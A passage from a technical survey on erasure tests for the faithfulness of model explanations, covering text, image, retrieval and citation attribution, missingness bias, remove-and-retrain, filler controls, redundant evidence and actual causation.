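Using probabilities reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the model is 95 per cent confident that the "good" sentence is positive and that the "bad" sentence is negative, and gives the text they share a 70 per cent chance of being positive. Comprehensiveness is then 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25 for "good" and 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65 for "bad". The two words played the same role in their sentences, so the difference comes entirely from the text around them.

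Ge and colleagues prefer to replace the highlighted parts with other values, looking for ones that change the label. They score an explanation method by dividing how often this succeeds by the average size of the changes. They tested the score on logistic regression, which is simple enough that the true reasons for its predictions are known. Their score matched those reasons more closely than existing erasure scores did.

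### Confident answers from a few leftover words

A tester can also delete the least important words, instead of the most important ones, and see what is left. Shi Feng and colleagues did this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) and called it input reduction. They repeatedly removed the least important word from an input, recalculating the importance of the remaining words each time, for as long as the model kept its original answer.

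Input reduction often left only one or two words that meant nothing to a human reader, instead of the key words one would expect. The model still remained about as confident as before. In one example, a model was given a passage about the inventor Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" It answered correctly with a confidence of 0.78. When input reduction cut the question down to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. People who saw only the reduced inputs did far worse than people who saw the originals.

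On the definition above, the sufficiency of "did" is 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, which is better than 0, the score when the model's confidence doesn't change. But "did" is not a plausible reason for the answer. A good sufficiency score shows only that the model still gives its answer when it sees just those words, not that the words justify the answer or that the model relied on them when it had the whole question. The model may be responding strangely to a one-word question because such an input is so unlike its training data.

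The same difficulty affects systems designed to be faithful. DeYoung and colleagues tested one design in which a first model selects a snippet of the text and a second model answers from that snippet alone. They regard such systems as inherently faithful because we know exactly which words the second model saw, but they note that this view assumes the two models are independent. If the two train together, the first model, which sees the full text, could learn to signal the answer through its choice of snippet, and any word could serve as the signal, even one like "did".

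### Blacking out parts of an image

The same tests work on image models. An occlusion map applies leave-one-out to patches of an image instead of words. A tester slides a blank square across the image, records how far the model's confidence falls at each position, and draws the results as a heat map.

To plot a deletion curve, the tester takes a ranking of image regions by importance, blanks them out starting with the most important, and records the model's confidence after each step. If the ranking is right, the curve falls steeply at the beginning. For an insertion curve, the tester starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the top regions first, and the curve should rise quickly. These measures closely resemble comprehensiveness and sufficiency. DeYoung and colleagues modelled their averaged score on an earlier deletion procedure for images.

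Chest X-rays are well suited to erasure tests because doctors know where the evidence should be. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) used about 93,000 X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They trained classifiers on complete images to detect an enlarged heart, pneumonia, collapsed lung tissue, air around the lung and fluid around the lung. They then tested the same classifiers on images with the lungs blacked out, and on images with everything except the lungs blacked out.

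For all five conditions, the classifiers did better with the lungs blacked out than with only the lungs visible. Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it, so guessing scores 0.5. With only the lungs visible, the AUC was near or below 0.5 for some conditions, including pneumonia. When Sourget and colleagues gradually enlarged the black area, the biggest drop in AUC for most conditions came only when it covered most of the image. For pneumonia, the AUC stayed above 0.5 until the whole image was black.

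Classifiers that do use the lungs could still produce some of these results. A mask that follows the edge of the lungs exactly leaves their outline visible. It also leaves the heart visible, because the heart lies between the lungs, and fluid can collect outside the masked area. An image showing only the two lungs on a black background is also unlike anything in the training data.

Sourget and colleagues addressed some of these objections by blacking out a whole rectangle around the lungs, which hides their shape and most of the heart. New classifiers trained on these altered images still reached an AUC of 0.74 for pneumonia, compared with 0.60 for a simple model given only the patient's year of birth and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. So the edges of these images contain something beyond those three facts that predicts pneumonia. This experiment is a partial-input baseline, because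 the new classifiers were trained on the altered images. It shows that the shortcut exists, while the erasure test on the original classifiers suggests that they used it.

The method does not always reveal a shortcut. Sourget and colleagues ran similar experiments on photographs of the retina, where the evidence for glaucoma is in a small area called the optic disc. Classifiers trained and tested without the disc scored 0.58, or 0.44 when a rectangle also hid its shape. Classifiers given only the disc scored 0.78, compared with 0.68 for those given complete images.

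A well-known experiment from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic also blanked out the lungs, but to answer a different question. Many groups were reporting that neural networks could diagnose COVID-19 from X-rays with over 90 per cent accuracy. Most took their COVID-19 images from a single online collection and their other images from elsewhere, so a network could succeed by recognizing which collection an image came from.

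Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, tested how easily a network could identify which collection an X-ray came from. They put a black square over the middle of every image in the COVID-19 collection and three others. The square was up to 300 pixels wide, on images whose shorter side was 360 pixels, so it hid most of the lungs. A network trained on these images could still distinguish every pair of collections with an AUC of at least 0.92, and some pairs with an AUC of 0.999.

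Maguolo and Nanni also trained networks to separate COVID-19 images from the rest, and tested them with non-COVID images from a collection left out of the training data. The AUC fell to between 0.36 and 0.68. Other groups' reported scores could therefore have come from recognizing which collection an image came from. But Maguolo and Nanni did not test the published networks, so they did not show that any particular COVID-19 detector ignored the lungs. They would have needed to run an erasure test on that detector to find out.

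Blacking out a region can also change a model's answer simply because the image now contains a black patch. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) controls for this in an audit of eight systems. For 452 questions, radiologists had marked the region that showed the finding. The audit blacked out that region and, in separate runs, an area of the same size in a corner or at an anatomically matched position. An answer that changes only when the marked region is blacked out depends on that region in particular. The systems were no more confident in correct answers that depended on the marked region than in correct answers that did not, so users cannot take high confidence as a sign that a system used the right region.

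### Removing retrieved documents

A language model that answers from search results may be given dozens of passages. The obvious erasure test is to remove them one at a time and measure how much less likely the model becomes to produce the same answer. This leave-one-out test takes 98 extra runs for a context of 98 sentences.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduced the cost by removing many sources at once. They call the general task context attribution, which means finding the parts of the context that led the model to write a particular statement. A source can be a document, a paragraph or a sentence. Their method has three steps:

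1. Choose a random subset of the sources, delete the rest, and calculate the probability that the model would write its original answer again. Repeat this a few dozen times with new subsets.
2. Fit a simple formula that predicts this probability from which sources were present.
3. Read off the weight of each source in the formula as its attribution score.

Let *v*ⱼ be 1 if source *j* is present and 0 if it is missing, and let *p* be the probability of the original answer. The formula is

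log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ.

The left side can take any value, so it suits a sum of weights better than a probability, which must stay between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent that reported a retailer's revenue as 48.2 billion dollars had the annual filing and a news article in its context. If the fit gives *b* = −2, a weight of 4 for the filing and a weight of 1 for the article, the predicted probability of "48.2 billion" is 95 per cent with both sources, 88 per cent with only the filing, 27 per cent with only the article and 12 per cent with neither.

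Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a statement usually depends on only a few sources. They therefore used LASSO, a type of regression that sets most weights to zero and needs far less data. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Because each run leaves out about half the sources, the method can also detect a source that leave-one-out would miss because another source repeats it.

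They checked the attributions in two ways. First, they deleted the highest-scoring sources and measured how much the answer's log-probability fell, which is comprehensiveness with log-probability in place of probability. Second, they deleted new random subsets of the sources and tested whether the scores predicted which deletions would lower the log-probability most.

This kind of attribution finds the sources that caused an answer, but those sources may not support it. If an agent copied the wrong year's revenue from a filing, the filing would still receive a high score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use such mismatches to look for errors, because a model may have misread its highest-scoring sources if they do not support its statement. Showing a model these sources made it much better at checking its own statements. The researchers also used the scores to cut irrelevant material from the context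 and to find text that an attacker had planted there.

Deleting a document can understate its influence when the tester attributes only one sentence of a longer answer, because the method holds fixed everything the model wrote before that sentence. If the agent states the revenue in its opening line and repeats it in its conclusion, it can copy the second figure from the first. Deleting the filing will then barely affect the conclusion, even if the first figure came from the filing.

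Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation these methods need. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out scores, for instance by scoring groups of sources before individual ones, or by using a smaller model to discard unpromising sources. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains a simple model to predict the effect of removing a source.

A separate question is whether these scores can reveal an answer that came from memory. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected them to. If a model relied on what it had learned in training, they wrote, context attribution would indicate this by not crediting any part of the context. Abbas and colleagues put this to the test. They already knew which answers came from memory, because they had swapped a value in the passages and seen whether the model kept the old one. They could then ask how well each attribution method separated the two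 groups, again using AUC:

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| ContextCite with 64 runs per answer (one model) | 0.51 |
| Leave-one-out (range over six models) | 0.54 to 0.67 |
| Removing all the passages at once (range over six models) | 0.62 to 0.75 |
| Change in the model's predictions at the disputed value when the passages are removed (average over six models) | 0.79 |

ContextCite did no better than guessing. The test used one model and only 35 answers from memory, and the margin of error runs from 0.41 to 0.61, so the method might be slightly better than guessing, but it seems unlikely to be much better.

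Abbas and colleagues offer a persuasive explanation. Deleting a passage removes support for every possible answer at once and does not force the model to choose between the passage and its memory. If the model has also memorized the retailer's revenue, "48.2 billion" may stay likely after the filing is deleted, whether the model originally took the figure from the filing or from memory.

Even the best signal in the table mostly reflects what the model could answer without the passages. Among answers that the model could also give without any passages, the AUC of this kind of signal fell to 0.65 for Qwen2.5-7B, and those are the cases where an auditor most needs help. The signal was also not accurate enough to act on. If missing an answer from memory counts *c* times as much as a false alarm, flagging reduces the weighted error total only when the share of flags that are right exceeds 1/(1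 + *c*), which is one half when the two errors count equally. Abbas and colleagues achieved a share of at most 0.45. With *c* = 3 the threshold is one quarter, and flagging reduced the weighted error total by 32 per cent for one model but by less than 8 per cent for the other five.

### Citations added after the answer

Wallat and colleagues describe systems in which a model writes its answer first and a separate search then looks for documents that agree with it. These citations cannot be faithful, because the model did not use the documents to write the answer, even if they support it. Other systems generate citations as part of the answer, and these may be faithful but are not guaranteed to be.

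Wallat and colleagues give two conditions that a faithful citation should meet. First, if someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or reach it by another route, such as a different document or its memory. Second, if someone adds irrelevant material elsewhere, the citation should stay where it was. They tested the second condition. The first is hard to test from outside the model, because an unchanged answer could mean that the model took another route.

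They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model designed for answering from documents, on real questions people had asked about topics covered by Wikipedia. After the model answered with citations, they took a short cited phrase from its answer, typically two to four word-pieces such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another document and asked the question again. The model cited the altered document in 12 per cent of cases when the document was chosen at random, 57 per cent when it was relevant but had not been cited before, and 55 per cent when the model had already cited it for something else.

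The last figure is difficult to interpret because Wallat and colleagues did not repeat the test without the planted phrase. Khan and Bhuyan made that comparison with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. As the opening section explains, planting words in such documents did not make the model cite them more often in the answer as a whole. But it did make the model cite them more often for the sentence that the words came from, raising the rate from almost zero to between 11 and 20 per cent.

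No such comparison is needed for relevant documents that the model had not cited, because removing the planted words restores the original input, where the model did not cite the document for that sentence. In these cases, Khan and Bhuyan's model followed the planted words 14 per cent of the time on the same kind of questions that Wallat and colleagues had used, compared with 57 per cent in Wallat and colleagues' experiment. On a fourth dataset, built from general web pages, the rate was 3 per cent. The two experiments differ in the model, the choice of words and the cases counted, so neither experiment gives a general rate for language models.

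Khan and Bhuyan also raise a doubt about the whole approach. Once someone has pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into a plot summary, the summary does contain those words, so a model instructed to cite the passages it was given might reasonably cite it. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often this innocent explanation applies. However, a mechanism of the kind they suspect does seem to exist. *How Do LLMs Cite?* examined the internals of an 8-billion-parameter model and found that its decision to cite depended heavily on whether a name in the question also appeared in the document.

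Khan and Bhuyan tested whether training models as search agents makes them cite more carefully, and found no improvement. They compared Qwen2.5-7B with three agents that other groups had built from it through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and receives a reward for success. To keep the comparison fair, they gave all four models the same five passages and did not let the agents run their own searches. On the Wikipedia questions, the agents' citations followed the planted words between 7.5 and 18.6 per cent of the time, compared with 9.1 to 14.8 per cent for the original model. On the web pages, one agent was slightly but clearly worse than the original. The experiment could have missed an improvement of a few percentage points, but probably not one of seven or more. The reward depended mainly on whether the final answer was right, so an agent that answered correctly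 was not penalised for citing the wrong passage.

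## What removal does to the input besides removing evidence

An erasure test can give a false positive, because deleting evidence also damages the input, and the model may change its answer in response to the damage. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a classifier of theirs correctly detecting a tumour in an intact brain scan. When they black out parts of the scan that are irrelevant to the diagnosis, the classifier switches to "healthy", even though the tumour is still visible.

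The damaged scan is off-distribution, meaning that it is unlike anything in the training data, so the model never learned how to respond to it. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) set a random 90 per cent of the pixels to a constant value in photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image classifiers. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a common network, fell from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent. New copies of the network trained on photographs damaged in the same way scored 63.5 per cent, so the surviving pixels still held most of the information needed to name the object. A tester who saw only the fall to 0.5 per cent would have greatly overestimated how much information the deletion removed.

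### Blanked-out patches

This distortion tends to push predictions toward particular categories. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small square patches of ImageNet photographs. With half of each image gone, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated categories, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". A photograph dotted with black patches looks a little like a crossword, so the network seems to have been classifying the pattern of black squares. With a quarter of the image missing, its new predictions were already largely unrelated to the picture. Its predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least important patches first.

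The bias can make an erasure test useless for comparing explanations. Jain and colleagues deleted the patches that four rankings rated most important to ResNet-50: one made for ResNet-50 itself, one for a copy trained from a different random start, one for another type of network, and one chosen at random. The deletions changed ResNet-50's answers at about the same rate under all four rankings, so the test could not distinguish a real explanation from a random one.

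Other fill colours caused the same problem. Blurring the patches reduced it, but people could still roughly recognize objects in fully blurred images, so blurring does not remove the evidence. Vision transformers allow a better method. They split an image into patches and process them as a set, so the tester can drop patches without leaving a blank area. With this method, the ranking made for the network itself clearly did best in the same test.

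### Retraining after the removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a more general repair, which they called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Use an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image by importance.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, at several levels from 10 to 90 per cent.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the damaged training images.
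4. Measure their accuracy on the damaged test images. The further it falls, the better the explanation method.

They first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried any information. They deleted the 12 useless features first, which is the worst possible order. When they did not retrain the model, accuracy soon fell, so a completely wrong ranking looked good. When they retrained it, accuracy held steady until all 12 useless features (75 per cent of the total) were gone.

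They then compared explanation methods with random deletion on three collections of photographs. For three popular methods, including the plain gradient, deleting the highest-ranked pixels hurt the retrained networks less than deleting pixels at random. None of the three beat a simple edge detector that ignores the network. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients from many noisy copies of an image, also did worse than random deletion. Two variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did much better than random deletion.

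The main objection to ROAR is that the retrained network is a different model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. That is a reasonable guess, but a fall in accuracy shows only that the remaining pixels cannot fully make up for the missing ones, which is a fact about the images. The original network may have ignored the missing pixels, or it may have relied on them heavily while the new network learned to use others. ROAR is therefore closer to a partial-input baseline than to a test of the model in use. It also takes a lot of computation, since each explanation method needs a new set of networks at every level of deletion.

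### Clues in the shape of the mask

Retraining also creates a new problem, because the new network can learn from the holes left by the deleted pixels. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image, and an explanation method correctly marks the object. Deleting the marked pixels leaves a hole on the same side, so a retrained network can learn to answer from the hole's position. Its accuracy then doesn't fall, and the explanation fails the test even though it is correct.

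Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), who give this example in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured the leak on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They trained a network on only the black-and-white masks that marked which pixels an explanation method had selected. It reached almost 80 per cent accuracy with the most revealing masks, compared with 85 per cent for a network given the full images.

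They describe the leak using mutual information, written *I*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let *C* be the correct category, *M* the shape of the mask and *x*′ the damaged image. Then

*I*(*x*′; *C*) = *I*(*x*′; *C* | *M*) + *I*(*M*; *C*) − *I*(*M*; *C* | *x*′).

The left side is all the information the damaged image carries about the category, which limits the accuracy of a retrained network. The tester wants only *I*(*x*′; *C* | *M*), the information in the surviving pixels once the shape of the mask is known. *I*(*M*; *C*) is the information in the shape alone, and *I*(*M*; *C* | *x*′) is what the shape would add for someone who already had the damaged image. If the holes are a uniform colour, their shape is already visible in the damaged image, so this last term is zero and nothing cancels the information from the shape.

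They disguise the removed pixels by replacing each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little random noise. The four neighbours that share a side with the pixel each have a weight of 1/6, and the four at the corners each have a weight of 1/12. They ranked eight explanation methods twice, once by deleting the most important pixels first and once by deleting the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with a uniform fill and 0.61 with the weighted average. With the weighted average, retraining also made little difference to the rankings, and skipping it reduced the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

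These results weaken ROAR's comparison with random deletion. A mask that follows the object can leak the category through its shape, while a random mask cannot because its shape is unrelated to the image, so the comparison was biased against any method that marks objects accurately. When Rong and colleagues deleted the most important pixels first, SmoothGrad moved from last to first among four related methods once they disguised the holes. Their photographs differed from most of those in the ROAR experiments, so this result does not directly overturn the earlier ranking, but it makes that ranking hard to trust. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and the test with disguised holes are biased by how blurry an explanation's map of important pixels is.

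### Training on masked text from the start

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) question the usual argument for retraining, which is that otherwise nobody can tell whether missing information or a strange input caused a drop in confidence. They argue that for a single trained model there is "no ambiguity", because the tester replaced part of the input and that changed the prediction. A model trained on such inputs might have responded differently, but it would be another model.

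This is right as a causal claim, because under the definition in the opening section, *A*(*E*, *c*) ≠ *A*(*E*′, *c*) is true however odd *E*′ may be. The trouble is that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data. Hase and colleagues imagine a model trained to label single words as positive or negative. A tester measures how much a word matters by replacing it with a mask symbol. That symbol never appeared in the training data for the task, so the model's response to it depends on the model's prior (its leanings before training on that data) and on the random seed that set its starting values. Every importance score compares the model's response to the real word with this arbitrary response.

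Their remedy is to train the model on each example alongside a masked copy that keeps only 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the words, chosen at random, and the same correct label. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points on six datasets but raised accuracy on damaged inputs by up to 22.9 points. It also changed the explanation scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. There, a random search for the most important words found explanations with an average comprehensiveness of 55.8 points for ordinary models and 31.6 for models trained on masked text.

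Hase and colleagues infer that strange inputs made high scores too easy to get. That probably explains much of the gap, but a model trained to answer from a few scattered words may also actually depend less on any particular word.

They also compared five ways of removing words from ordinary models' input. Replacing words with the mask symbol and blocking attention to them disrupted the models least. Averaging over plausible substitutes suggested by a language model was often more than ten points worse than the best method, perhaps because a fluent substitute has a meaning of its own. Once the models were trained on masked text, the differences among the retested methods almost disappeared.

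Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, developed this approach for models such as RoBERTa that learn language by filling in masked words. They leave half the examples in each training batch intact and mask between 0 and 100 per cent of the words in each of the others. When every word is masked, a model should still do at least as well as always guessing the most common label. Ordinary fine-tuned models fell below that baseline, while models trained on masked text reached it. Training on masked text did not reduce accuracy on intact text across 16 datasets.

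Madsen and colleagues also check whether a masked input is unusual for the model by comparing the model's internal activity on that input with its activity on randomly masked examples. This check can reveal a problem, but passing it doesn't prove that the input is normal. The larger limitation is that the method requires training the model on masked inputs before it is put into use. The method also doesn't directly apply to models that write text one word at a time, as commercial chatbots and agents do.

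### Adjusting the scores afterwards

Two other repairs correct the model's outputs without changing the model. In *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) score each damaged image from 0 to 1 for how typical it looks, then multiply the model's probability by that score. If the model is 90 per cent confident about an image with a score of 0.3, the corrected probability is 0.27. This reduces the influence of the strangest images, but it requires a second trained model to recognize them.

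Sridhar and colleagues instead correct the model's general lean towards certain answers. They measure the lean by comparing how often the model chooses each answer *k* on intact inputs (*p*ₖ) and on damaged ones (*q*ₖ):

bias = the sum over all answers of *q*ₖ log(*q*ₖ / *p*ₖ).

If a classifier labels 50 per cent of intact scans healthy and 80 per cent of damaged ones, the bias is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19 with natural logarithms. If the shares stayed the same, it would be 0. The correction scales and shifts the model's raw scores for the possible answers, using values fitted so that the model tends to give damaged inputs the same answers it gave the intact ones. On brain scans, the correction reduced the bias from 0.170 to 0.009. Filling the holes with the average colour reduced it only to 0.097, while retraining on damaged scans reduced it to 0.0007.

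The correction is meant to restore the original answer even when the damage removed real evidence, but it can mask little of that loss because it applies the same simple adjustment to every input. It also requires a fixed list of answers and the model's raw score for each, and companies that sell access to large language models often do not provide those scores.

### Four ways to remove one sentence

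Suppose the retailer's filing contains the sentence "Net sales for fiscal 2024 were 48.2 billion dollars." An auditor who wants to know whether the agent used it can change it in four ways:

| Method | What the agent reads instead | What stays the same | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing | Every other word | The filing is shorter, and later text moves up |
| Neutral filler | "This page also lists the company's directors and offices." | Length, style and general subject | The page now makes a new, irrelevant statement |
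| Random swap | "The museum opened its new east wing in March." | Length and ordinary grammar | The sentence doesn't belong in a filing |
| Plausible replacement | "Net sales for fiscal 2024 were 51.7 billion dollars." | Everything except the figure | The filing now supports a different answer |

The plausible replacement disturbs the filing least, but only if the rest of the filing agrees with it. If the next line says that sales rose 4 per cent from 46.3 billion, the agent can work out that 51.7 billion must be wrong. The auditor would also have to change the 4 per cent to 12.

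### When nobody can retrain the model

An auditor testing a large commercial model can usually work only with inputs and written answers. Recent experiments on language models show that the way evidence is removed still matters. *ICE* (2026), a method for testing explanations, avoids mask symbols for models that write one word at a time, because the symbols lead to degenerate output. It uses both deletion and random replacement with words from other examples, because a single method would mix the effect of losing the evidence with damage specific to that method.

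Hiding text from the model while keeping its place in the sequence is no safer. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), models had to find information in a context of about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They were right 96 to 99 per cent of the time when the irrelevant filler was visible, but only 48 to 54 per cent when it was hidden this way. Hiding text was one of the least disruptive methods for the older models that Hase and colleagues tested, so the best method for one kind of model can be a bad one for another. Blank space can also lower accuracy more than neutral text does. On exam questions, a small model scored 59.1 per cent with no filler, 57.5 with 4,096 tokens of neutral text and 36.0 with the same amount of blank space.

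Filler should therefore be readable text that matches the original in length and format. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) recommends random text of equal length as a standard control, which takes one extra run per example. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) tests how a model's earlier replies affect its later ones. Its control replaces a reply with a neutral phrase, repeated to the same word count. Comparing this control with one that uses the short phrase only once separates the effect of losing content from the effect of losing length, although a phrase repeated dozens of times is itself unusual. For an agent, the auditor can replace a tool return with filler of exactly the same length in bytes.

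Even a well-matched filler can mislead the model. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) gave a model a problem with several proposed solutions. A control condition replaced these with solutions to unrelated problems. Accuracy was 16.4 points lower than with no solutions, and 104 of the 192 wrong outputs matched an answer to one of the unrelated problems. If the retailer's auditor fills the gap with another company's revenue, the agent may report that figure. Filler without figures avoids this but matches the format less closely. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) addresses this trade-off by using three fillers in a test of mathematics problems: other problems with solutions, the same problems without solutions, and ordinary prose. If all three give the same result, the filler's content is unlikely to be the cause.

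Repeating DeYoung and colleagues' comparison with random deletion also helps, especially when the inputs are unfamiliar. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained a model on one collection of film reviews and tested it on that collection and another. Deleting the words with the most attention gave a comprehensiveness score of 0.31 on the familiar reviews and 0.32 on the unfamiliar ones. Deleting random words gave 0.16 and 0.27, so attention's advantage shrank from 0.15 to 0.05. Without the random comparison, the explanations would have seemed equally good on both collections.

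It also helps to compare results with a baseline for performance without useful information. In tests on tables of data, Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *BASED-XAI*, compare a model's performance on altered inputs with that of a model trained on shuffled labels, which has learned nothing useful. They suspect that performance below this baseline reflects strange inputs as well as lost information. For the retailer's agent, a similar baseline is its accuracy with no filing. If it does worse with a partly blanked filing, the blanking has probably done harm beyond removing evidence.

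Put together, these checks can distinguish damage from dependence. Suppose an auditor runs two agents 20 times under each condition and counts how often they answer "48.2 billion":

| Change to the filing | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| Revenue sentence deleted | 4 | 4 |
| Neutral filler in its place | 5 | 19 |
| Random swap in its place | 3 | 20 |
| Another sentence of equal length deleted | 20 | 5 |

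Deleting the revenue sentence has the same effect on both agents. But Agent B does almost as badly when an unrelated sentence is deleted, and it recovers when the deleted text is replaced with something else, so the deletion itself is probably causing the problem. Agent A's answer changes under all three ways of removing the revenue sentence but not when another sentence is removed, which is good evidence that the answer depends on the revenue sentence.

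Even if all the removals give the same result, other explanations remain possible, because each removal leaves the filing without a revenue figure. An agent told to answer only from the filing might then say that it cannot find the figure, even if it originally recalled 48.2 billion from training. Replacing the figure with a plausible one helps because the filing still contains a figure for the agent to use.

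## Why an unchanged answer does not prove the evidence was ignored

Suppose an auditor deletes only the revenue figure from the retailer's filing, and the agent still answers "48.2 billion". The agent may still have used the filing for its first answer if the model also learned the figure in training, because it could then have relied on memory for the second.

In the simplest case, either source is enough to produce the answer:

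| Figure in the filing | Figure in memory | Agent answers "48.2 billion" |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes |
| no | yes | yes |
| yes | no | yes |
| no | no | no |

Deleting the figure from the filing moves the agent from the first row to the second, where the answer is the same. The filing affects the answer only in the last two rows, where the model has no memory of the figure. This is redundancy, in which two or more sources are each enough to produce the same answer.

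### Two documents that repeat one fact

Documents can also be redundant with each other. Suppose the agent opens both the filing and a press release that gives the same figure:

| Documents that contain the figure | Answer if the model has not memorized it | Answer if the model has memorized it |
|---|---|---|
| Filing and press release | 48.2 billion | 48.2 billion |
| Press release only | 48.2 billion | 48.2 billion |
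| Filing only | 48.2 billion | 48.2 billion |
| Neither | no figure | 48.2 billion |

Removing the figure from one document never changes the answer. Removing it from both does, but only if the model has not memorized it.

Such repetition is common. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, studied questions about long PDFs in which annotators had marked the evidence. For about 20 per cent of the questions, a required fact also appeared elsewhere in the document. This was true of 14 of the 26 questions about financial reports, since the same figure often appears in several statements.

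Yuan and colleagues then hid parts of the pages from four models, using questions the models had answered correctly and whose supporting fact appeared more than once. The models still got 76 to 94 per cent right when only the marked location was hidden, but 20 to 53 per cent when every known copy was hidden. Depending on the model, 41 to 56 per cent of the answers stayed correct until the other copies were hidden too, so hiding only the marked location would have missed that these answers depended on the fact. Each model was tested on only 25 to 32 questions, but hiding random lines of the same total area changed far fewer answers.

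A single passage can also be redundant, as when an agent can work out the deleted revenue from the previous year's sales and the growth rate. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small models on intact number sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8, and then corrupted some of the numbers. With 40 per cent of the numbers corrupted, one model still continued about half of the sequences correctly. They caution that the same output does not show that the model did the same computation.

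Some attribution methods treat an unchanged answer as a sign that the model answered from memory. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) extends leave-one-out scores to label each passage as either a source of the answer or something the model already knew. If no single deletion makes the answer less likely, the rule labels every passage as already known. Two copies of a press release could both get this label even if the model had never encountered the company before, because deleting one copy leaves the other to support the answer.

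### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers and lawyers have long dealt with the same problem. Under the "but for" test, one event is a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. A removal test applies this standard to evidence by checking whether the agent would have given the same answer without the filing.

The but-for test fails in two well-known kinds of case, illustrated here with standard examples from *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015). In overdetermination, several causes operate and each is sufficient on its own. For example, lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either would have burned the forest down. In preemption, one cause acts before another can. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. Billy's would have broken the bottle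 a moment later, so the but-for test wrongly implies that Suzy's throw was not a cause. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that experiments on neural networks systematically miss overdetermined causes for the same reason.

Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, keep the but-for test but apply it while holding other factors at chosen values. Informally, the figure in the filing is an actual cause of the answer if three conditions hold:

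1. The filing contained the figure, and the agent gave it as its answer.
2. With some other factors held at chosen values, removing the figure changes the answer. Restoring the figure must bring the answer back, even if intermediate steps go as they did in the original run.
3. The cause includes nothing superfluous.

In the first truth table, the auditor can hold memory at "no". Removing the figure then moves the agent from the third row to the fourth, and the answer disappears, so the filing is a cause. By the same argument, memory is also a cause. Halpern later proposed a stricter version, which allows other factors to be held only at their actual values. Memory must then stay at "yes", so the filing alone is not a cause. The filing and memory together are the cause, and each is part of it.

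Neither version can tell from this table which source the agent actually used. To separate Suzy from Billy, Halpern and Pearl add variables for whose rock hit the bottle. The equivalent for the agent is whether it copied the figure or recalled it. Consider two agents that both fit the truth table:

- The reading-first agent copies the figure from the filing and tries its memory only if it finds nothing there.
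- The recall-first agent uses its memory and consults the filing only if it remembers nothing.

In the original run, the reading-first agent copied the figure from the filing and recalled nothing. If the auditor removes the figure and also prevents the agent from recalling it, the agent has no answer. The filing was therefore the cause, and memory was an unused backup. For the recall-first agent, memory was the cause and the filing was the backup. Deleting the figure without blocking recall leaves both agents' answers unchanged, so the auditor needs other evidence of whether the agent read the figure or recalled it.

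### Removing all the copies at once

The most direct response to redundant documents is to remove every copy together, and the main difficulty is finding them all. Yuan and colleagues hid every block of text that contained the key figure or phrase. This changed the answers about as often as hiding all the annotated copies, but only 27 per cent of the extra blocks this method hid were real copies, because a string such as "41%" can mean different things in different places.

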